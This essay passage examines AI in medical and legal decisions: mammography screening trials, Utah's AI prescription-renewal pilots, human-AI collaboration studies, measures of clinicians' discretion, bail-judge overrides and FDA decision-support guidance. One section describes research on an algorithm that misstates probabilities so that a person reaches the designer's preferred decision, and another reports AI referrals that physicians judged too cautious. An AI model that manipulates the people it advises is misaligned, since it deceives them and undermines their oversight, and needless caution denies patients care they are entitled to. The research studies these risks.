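*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the AI arrangement or to two readers without AI. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of ruling out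 an increase of 20% or more.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. These percentages imply that about 338 cancers were detected with AI and 262 without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93). Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, when treatment is harder, and others might never have caused harm. The trial doesn't yet show how many were of each kind. Its result also combines two uses of AI, because the software both set the number of readers and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

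Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. A programme could go further and let the AI discard the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which discarding exams below a cautious threshold reduced the reading work by 17% but excluded 1% of the exams that showed cancer. In a programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women, this would mean about six missed cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists would use the time saved.

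### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. If a case is complex or the information conflicts, the AI has to pass it to a physician.

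The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases.

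The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the AI had not yet renewed any prescriptions alone. A group of drugs can move to the second phase only after 250 renewals in that group and with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original terms required only 250 renewals in total. The pilot was set to run until October 2026 unless the office decided to extend it.

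Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| The AI recommended renewal and the first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| The AI passed the case on and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
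| The AI passed the case on and the physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and found most of them appropriate. Only about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals had neither physician's approval. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so even a perfect system might not have agreed with them much more often.

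But agreement is incomplete evidence of safety. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each request on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not see what it had failed to ask. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe unsupervised. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

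A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been overly cautious. That may well help patients, but the extra renewals would be ones the AI had not approved before, so the agreement rate for its earlier recommendations would be weak evidence about them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy, that once a health system has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received.

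In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that physicians still reviewed every renewal. That reason supports continuing the first phase, but the board's main concern was renewals that no physician reviews beforehand.

Utah has since allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the plan, which began in September. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the pilot excludes severe acne. Acne is a sensible place to start because mistakes with these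 treatments are usually mild and easy to reverse.

These arrangements leave people very different chances to intervene.

| System | What the AI settles alone | Who can intervene | Who sees the cases it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | That a patient can wait a year for the next test | The patient's doctor, who can refer anyway | No one routinely |
| MASAI | That one radiologist is enough | That radiologist, before the woman gets her result | One radiologist |
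| Doctronic, phase one | No renewals | A physician, before the pharmacy gets the order | A physician, in every case |
| Doctronic, phase three (planned) | A renewal | The pharmacist or the patient, by asking for a physician | A physician, for a random sample |
| Nolla, stage two | A first prescription for acne | The patient, by asking for a physician | A physician, in a daily review |

### Automating compared with advising

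A hospital whose AI is better than its clinicians at some cases could also keep the clinicians in charge and show them the AI's predictions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compare this policy with automating every case and with automating only the cases in which the AI is confident. Their method estimates how often people are right when they see a given prediction. The AI should then decide the cases in which it would be right more often than people who see its prediction.

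An online experiment tested this with people who checked whether statements were true. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Automation was valuable, but showing people the predictions added a negligible benefit. As with shortlists, a person with the final say over a much more accurate AI can introduce more errors than she corrects.

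*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. If people combined their own evidence with the AI's perfectly, they would always add something, so automation would never be best. But people tend to count overlapping evidence twice, like the clinician with the fluid on the X-ray. In the model, this mistake means that the AI does better alone once it is accurate enough. If its information largely duplicates the person's, it only has to be more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps less, the AI needs a larger lead in accuracy.

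In the hiring experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, by contrast, people with well-designed advice did better than the algorithm could have done alone. This may be because those participants knew something the algorithm did not, whereas people who check public statements have much less private knowledge. A radiologist who reads screening scans of women she has never met is more like the fact-checkers. The breathless man's clinician is more like the hiring managers, because the clinician can examine his calves.

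### The case for routine automation and its costs

Letting AI decide routine cases alone can improve the care clinicians give in other cases. Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and are in short supply, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. If a doctor signs a hundred refills without reading them, her approval takes time and protects nobody. If the AI approves them alone, the hospital at least knows that no one has checked them and that it needs another safeguard.

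Unusual patients are the main reason for caution. The AI can refer a case to a clinician only if something in its data marks the case as difficult, and the breathless man's record doesn't include his swollen calf. Average error rates can also hide harm to a small group. Van Kolfschooten notes that skin-cancer software may do worse for Black patients if its training data included too few of them. Suppose 30 of the 600 easy scans come from such a group, and the AI makes errors on six of them, or 20%. If it makes six more errors on the other 570, its overall error rate is still 2%. Yet those 30 patients would be better off with clinicians, who err on 8%. A hospital can detect this only by measuring errors separately for each group.

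Clinicians may also lose skills they still need for the cases they receive. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain the drop. These doctors still performed every procedure, whereas under deferral clinicians would stop seeing whole classes of cases. Trainees might suffer most, because they learn what is normal from easy scans. A hospital could still send clinicians some easy scans, which would also let it compare clinicians with the AI, but it would lose part of the saving.

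The remaining drawback is that no person has judged the case. Utah requires a licensed physician's name on every renewal and leaves patients free to sue. This settles who is responsible for a mistake, but in the third phase the named physician may never have heard of the patient. She could explain the protocol she approved, but not why it was right for this person. Many patients might accept that for a cream or a stable blood-pressure drug in return for a quicker answer, but it would be much harder to accept after a missed clot.

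Checking a sample of the closed cases is better for detecting that a system is getting worse than for catching individual mistakes. If the AI decides 600 scans alone and makes 12 errors, a 10% sample contains only about one of them. If a new scanner raises the number of errors to 60, the sample contains about six, which should be enough to prompt an investigation, but by then about 54 other patients would already have had a wrong result.

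## Measuring how much choice people really exercise

A clinician may have full formal authority to accept or reject an AI recommendation and still exercise almost no choice. Researchers can measure how much people contribute to such decisions in several ways, but all of them can give misleading results.

### Four measures

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The share of recommendations the person departs from | Whether she judged the cases in which she agreed |
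| Switch rate | Among cases where her first answer differed from the AI's, the share in which she changed to the AI's | Cases where they agreed from the start |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | Why she moved |
| Unexplained share | The uncertainty about her action that remains once we know the recommendation, divided by the uncertainty without it | Whether judgement or chance accounts for what remains |

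None of the four shows whether the person's choices were any good.

The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because a hospital's software usually records it. The next two measures require the clinician to answer before she sees the AI's output. Suppose she puts the chance of heart failure at 40%, the AI estimates 80%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

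If the clinician's first estimate already matches the AI's, the formula divides by zero, so the measure leaves out every case of full agreement. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half adopted the advice and the others ignored it. A clinician may change her estimate for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as noticing the patient's swollen ankles between her two answers. Asking for a first answer makes her form one, which she might not do on an ordinary day.

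Asking people how much they relied on the AI is not a good substitute for measuring it. A review by Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describes an experiment in which automation bias contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI, yet in interviews the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which people's sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had actually contributed.

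### The share that the AI leaves unexplained

The fourth measure comes from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018). Its main example is a weapon that identifies targets but needs a human operator. The paper uses this example because governments often promise to keep a person involved without saying how much that person must contribute.

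Let R be the recommendation and A the action the person takes. The measure uses entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible actions have probabilities p, then H(A) is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. H(A|R) is the average entropy of the action that remains once we know the recommendation. The person's share is

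H(A|R) / H(A)

Suppose the software recommends a scan for half of all patients, and clinicians override 5% of the recommendations of each kind. Half of the patients still get a scan, so H(A) is 1. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict the action with 95% certainty, and the remaining entropy is

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

The clinicians' share is therefore about 0.29. If they override 20% of recommendations in each direction, it is about 0.72. The share is larger than the override rate because no one can tell from the recommendation alone which cases the clinicians will override.

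| Clinician | Override rate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 0% | 0 |
| Judges every case herself and always reaches the AI's answer | 0% | 0 |
| Overrides a few recommendations | 5% | 0.29 |
| Overrides more of them | 20% | 0.72 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

A clinician who decides at random gets the highest possible share, and one who agrees with the software after careful, independent thought gets the same share as one who agrees without reading anything. The share also depends on how often the software makes each recommendation. If it recommends a scan for only 10% of patients and clinicians again override 5% of each kind of recommendation, their share rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because almost a third of all scans now result from overrides.

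A low share may also reflect good judgement. Douer and Meyer calculated the share for a perfectly rational operator who knew exactly how reliable the system was. In their example, if the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her share was below 20%. If the two were about equally good, her share was 40% to 60% when both were accurate and 60% to 80% when both were poor. Her share was higher when she valued the outcomes differently from the system's designers. With a system three times as good as she was, it was normally under 10%, but it rose to between 40% and 50% if her preferences were very different.

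The model gives the same share to an operator who has to approve each action and to one who can only veto it, since both have the same information and the final word. By this measure, the breathless man's clinician would have as much influence over the order with a ten-minute countdown as over a recommendation. But the calculation ignores time, so it would be wrong for a clinician who is busy with another patient when the countdown ends.

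### Steering a person through recommendations

Even someone who never quite follows the advice may still make the decision the system's designer wants. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns how a person responds to recommendations and then adjusts the recommendations to produce a particular decision.

In one example, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities, acting as if the odds of repayment were the square root of the odds he reads. When the algorithm truthfully reports an 80% chance of repayment (odds of 4 to 1), he decides as if the chance were 67% (2 to 1). If it instead reports 94% (about 16 to 1), he decides as if the chance were 80% (4 to 1), as the designer wanted.

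Suppose the manager's own first estimate was 50%. Although the designer determined the result exactly, the manager's weight of advice would be (80 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 0.68, as though he had kept about a third of the decision for himself.

This kind of control is possible whenever some recommendation would lead the person to the designer's preferred decision. It fails if no advice would lead them there, as with a judge who never gives a light sentence for a certain crime. The designer also has to know how the person responds to advice. Xu and Dean prove that an algorithm can often learn this from past decisions, even if all its advice at the time was honest. For the type of response in the example, it is enough for the records to include two applicants who looked the same to the manager but received different scores, and enough variety among the other applicants.

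A person who notices the manipulation can correct for it. If the person and the designer want different things, the designer then has a reason to exaggerate more, and the person has a reason to discount the advice more. In the model, this escalation stops only when the algorithm gives ranges, such as "between 60% and 80%", because the person could use an exact figure to work out the truth and then follow their own preferences. If the two parties' aims differ enough, the advice conveys no information.

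The model assumes that the algorithm knows the ideal decision and that the person knows nothing the algorithm doesn't. A clinician who has found a swollen calf that the algorithm doesn't know about is harder to steer, because the designer can't predict what she will do with that information. Where the assumptions roughly hold, Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designer gets the desired outcome and the person takes the blame.

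Recommendations can influence decisions even without such personal tailoring. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the predictions of risk did not. According to Albright, a recommendation changes the downside of a decision for the judge, much like the fear of blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

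### Bail judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people use their discretion well. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points-based score predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and the software recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of such misconduct. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

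These overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. First, a judge may depart from the advice because she wants to release more people, not because she thinks she can predict misconduct better. The researchers therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Second, nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges nearly at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could extend the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if all those defendants went free.

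On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The measures of exercised discretion would not have revealed this. The software recommended detention in 16% of cases. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 88% went free before trial, as did 54% of those it recommended detaining. By Douer and Meyer's formula, the recommendation leaves about 90% of the uncertainty about who went free unexplained. Part of that depends on whether defendants could pay their bail, but the judges clearly exercised a great deal of choice. The override rate would not have revealed the problem either, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode the software about equally often, and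 for defendants with similar records.

The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an address in another state, and were less likely to release low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

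The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably who the six best are, so they are a poor basis for letting those six override the software and making the others follow it. Public pressure doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges who were about to face a contested election followed recommendations to detain much more often, but misconduct changed little.

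Angelova and colleagues review studies of other professions, which have mixed results. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. But physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can test people's judgement more directly by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

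| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No real AI produced the suggestions, so the result does not depend on an old model. But the initial run of correct suggestions may have made the radiologists unusually trusting.

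Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all the participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the researchers gave 44 physicians six invented cases and let them consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group could see correct advice, and the other could see advice with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

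The trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the groups does not measure automation bias alone. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians with AI training. They worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a green, amber or red light for each case. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly range from about 1 to 14 points.

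The lights came from three other AI models that had rated the advice. The physicians may have overridden the first model more wisely because they followed the lights. That could be very useful in a hospital, but it is weak evidence that the physicians had become better at finding errors themselves.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1. This matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves to test how physicians reacted. However, a newer model would presumably make fewer errors, and those might be harder to spot.

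Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's help in preparing for consultations. A classifier trained to detect chatbot use from physicians' notes did little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These physicians are therefore unlikely to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, so the result does not show that they would have caught its mistakes.

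### When a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. All the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the average is a poor guide to current systems. The difference between the two cases is more likely to last, and as AI improves, it will be better than people at more tasks. A JAMA essay that Medical Economics describes argues that physicians who oversee a consistently better AI might make care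 worse.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out exactly when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, for decisions with two possible answers. In the simplest version, the person never changes an answer on which she and the AI already agree, so the team's answer differs from the AI's only when she overrides it. Each override either corrects an AI error or introduces a new one, so the team beats the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. By the same reasoning, the team beats the person alone only if more than half of her switches to the AI's answer are right.

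They checked these conditions on seven sets of clinical data. In each study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right | Switches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
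| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 83% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 75% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 88% |

Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in the last three studies. These were also the only studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The large gain on spinal X-rays may be unreliable, because the counts add up to 288 readings, but the paper describes seven doctors and 12 images, which would give only 84. Most of the other studies used simulated AI, and none of the AIs was right more than 83% of the time, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what clinicians could achieve with today's best systems.

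Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians relied on the AI too little. In the knee study, radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times and kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI had the right one. Across the four studies, the totals were 169 and 1,339. The clinicians exercised plenty of discretion, and their patients would have been better off if the clinicians had followed the AI more often.

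This seems to contradict the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions far too readily. One likely reason for the difference is that the clinicians in these seven studies had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. People can rely on AI too much in one setting and too little in another, so a hospital can't assume that encouraging more overrides, or fewer, will improve its decisions.

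As the AI improves, a clinician must also wrongly reject a smaller share of its right answers for her overrides to help overall. Suppose she catches 60% of the AI's errors and gives the right answer each time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, and she corrects 120. She can wrongly reject up to 120 of its 800 right answers, or 15%, before the team does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she corrects 30 of its 50 errors and can wrongly reject only 30 of its 950 right answers, or about 3%.

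### What makes an override informative

People can meet that standard when they know something the system doesn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later calculated what they should have been. The workers followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

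The workers had heard the caller's account, so they had evidence to compare with the score. Physicians who read an invented case usually have no information beyond what the AI was given, so they can catch an error only by reasoning better than it does. The study shows that people can tell good advice from bad in their daily work. It does not show that the hotline workers' final decisions were right, since nobody knows how every child would have fared under the opposite decision.

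Having extra information does not by itself make an override useful. All the bail judges had facts that the algorithm did not use, yet most of them made worse decisions when they overrode its advice. A useful override requires a fact that predicts the outcome and is missing from the AI's data. The breathless man's swollen calf is such a fact. A clinician's memory of another patient who died of a clot last week is also missing from the data, but it does not help predict whether this man has one.

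She also needs time to find such a fact and think about it. Janhonen and colleagues identify time pressure and workload as causes of complacency. They argue that if no clinician could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, the software is replacing the clinician's decision, even if the vendor sells it as support. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A few of them still did better than the algorithm, so lack of time can't fully explain the others' mistakes.

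The case for feedback is plausible but less well tested. A judge who detains someone never learns whether he would have come back to court, but she may well hear about a release that went badly. Similarly, if the breathless man's clinician rejects the diagnosis of heart failure and orders a scan, she soon finds out whether he has a clot, but if she rejects a recommendation to scan and sends him home, she may find out only if he returns. To give her fair feedback, the hospital would have to follow up both kinds of override. None of the studies described here tested whether such follow-up improves people's later overrides.

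Even with complete follow-up, judging one clinician takes many cases. A clinician who sees 1,000 recommendations and overrides 5% of them makes 50 overrides. If 30 turn out to be right, she might be good at spotting errors, but there is also about a one in ten chance of getting at least 30 heads in 50 coin tosses. A hospital would learn more by pooling the overrides of a whole department and sorting them by reason. It could then check, for example, whether overrides based on a new examination finding are right more often than those based on a general doubt about the software.

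## How the law draws the line between support and decision

A hospital can study its clinicians' overrides only after they have used a system for some time. Lawmakers and regulators usually have to classify software before then, so they look at what they can check in advance, such as the form of the output, the data behind it and the urgency of the decision. The EU's highest court has also looked at what people do with a score. As a result, the same output can count as support under one law and as a decision under another.

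### Four American criteria

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the FDA can require the manufacturer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| Data | Avoid acquiring or analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors |
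| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline |
| Support | Support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or give recommendations about them |
| Review | Let the professional examine the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software |

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. The FDA publishes non-binding guidance on how it interprets the criteria, so companies can see what it intends to enforce.

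The model used for the breathless man in the emergency department is a device under the data criterion because it analyzes his X-ray, whether the screen shows a recommendation, a list or a set of probabilities. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that produces a ranked list of diagnoses from an image. Software that takes a measurement from an ultrasound is also a device, even though it leaves the clinician nearly all of the decision.

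The form of the output matters only when the software works from other kinds of data. Suppose a woman who has been mildly breathless for months visits a clinic. Her case is not urgent. The model reads only text, including a radiologist's written report, and estimates a 55% chance of heart failure, 35% of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 10% of anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells).

### One answer or a list

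In 2022, the FDA said that software fails the support criterion if it gives a specific output or directive. Software could pass with a list of options, even a ranked one, but not with a single answer, because the agency was concerned about over-reliance. The FDA treated a probability or risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, and a treatment plan for a particular patient as a directive.

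In the case of the woman at the clinic, the software would have been a device if it had output "heart failure" or "heart failure, 55%", but not if it had output a ranked list of her three possible diagnoses. A company could therefore have avoided regulation by removing the probabilities, which are the most useful part of the output for a clinician with her own findings.

A common complaint, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, was that the rule made developers build artificial choices into their tools when guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. If one antibiotic is clearly right for an infection, showing the clinician a second drug doesn't help them decide and gives them a chance to choose the wrong one. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022), by the law firm Covington, questioned where the agency had found this limit in the statute. It also pointed out that the FDA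 was inconsistent in counting drug-interaction warnings as exempt support, since such a warning usually gives one specific message and may concern an urgent decision.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the support criterion, but the agency will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the earlier passage contrasting a single output with a list was removed, and calls the change a bit confusing. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Software covered by the enforcement policy is still legally a device, and a later administration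 could start enforcing the rules without a new law.

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products.

| The FDA will not enforce the device rules | The FDA will |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
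| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
| Drafts a report with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection |

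The first three pairs differ mainly in how soon somebody has to act, and the other two mainly in the kind of data. None of these distinctions depends on how many options the clinician sees. The change also helps developers of software that drafts treatment plans, who can now avoid enforcement if a professional has to finalise the plans.

### When is only one option appropriate?

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Covington and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) both point out. The National Law Review adds that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

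One of the FDA's examples describes software that may show several possible diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA therefore seems willing to accept conformal shortlists if they shrink to a single diagnosis only when the alternatives are that unlikely.

The woman at the clinic has a 35% chance of lung disease, which is not remote, so software that gave only heart failure as her diagnosis would presumably stay under the device rules. But a company could have the software recommend a test instead. An ultrasound of the heart might be the only sensible next test even though her diagnosis is uncertain, and software that recommends it might then qualify. The number of appropriate options depends on whether the software is choosing a diagnosis, a test or a treatment.

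Software that decides for each patient whether to show alternative diagnoses poses another problem. If it is overconfident, it will hide diagnoses it should have shown, and the clinician will see a single answer when she most needs a list. A regulator could test how often the hidden diagnoses turn out to be right, but the guidance sets no limit on that rate.

The cardiovascular example has another problem. A predicted risk does not choose among options, so it is unclear what the single appropriate option would be. The FDA may mean that long-term risk scores are acceptable. That would be a reasonable policy and would reverse the agency's 2022 treatment of risk scores, but it would not follow from the single-option rule.

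### Time and the chance to review

The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician has too little time to consider other information. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the support criterion and the review criterion. The revised guidance of 6 January 2026 dropped urgency from the support criterion, apart from a reference that the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The agency reissued the document on 29 January to correct leftover wording of this kind.

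The change makes little practical difference, because urgent software still fails the review criterion. The FDA says that clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation during a critical, time-sensitive task. Alarms for sepsis and stroke therefore still count as devices, as does software that uses daily readings of heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure to predict whether a heart failure patient will be admitted to hospital.

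This test is crude, but it is easy to apply before anyone uses the software. Hospitals can still use urgent tools, but the manufacturer must answer to the FDA for their safety, which is sensible when clinicians cannot check the advice. The 2026 guidance still exempts drug-interaction warnings, which is inconsistent. The alert that blocked prescriptions in the Philadelphia trial would be harder to defend as a mere notification.

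A clinician who has time to review a recommendation also needs the information to do so. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method and test results in plain language, and that the output identify any missing patient data. Two of the agency's examples show that listing options is not enough for an exemption. One program lists treatments for kidney failure. It is exempt because it names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match them and reports missing information. Another program lists treatments for depression in order of priority. It is a device because it does not supply the full studies or identify which ones best fit the patient.

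The review criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. A developer can meet it with an excellent explanation that nobody opens, so the criterion protects clinicians' formal discretion better than their use of it.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

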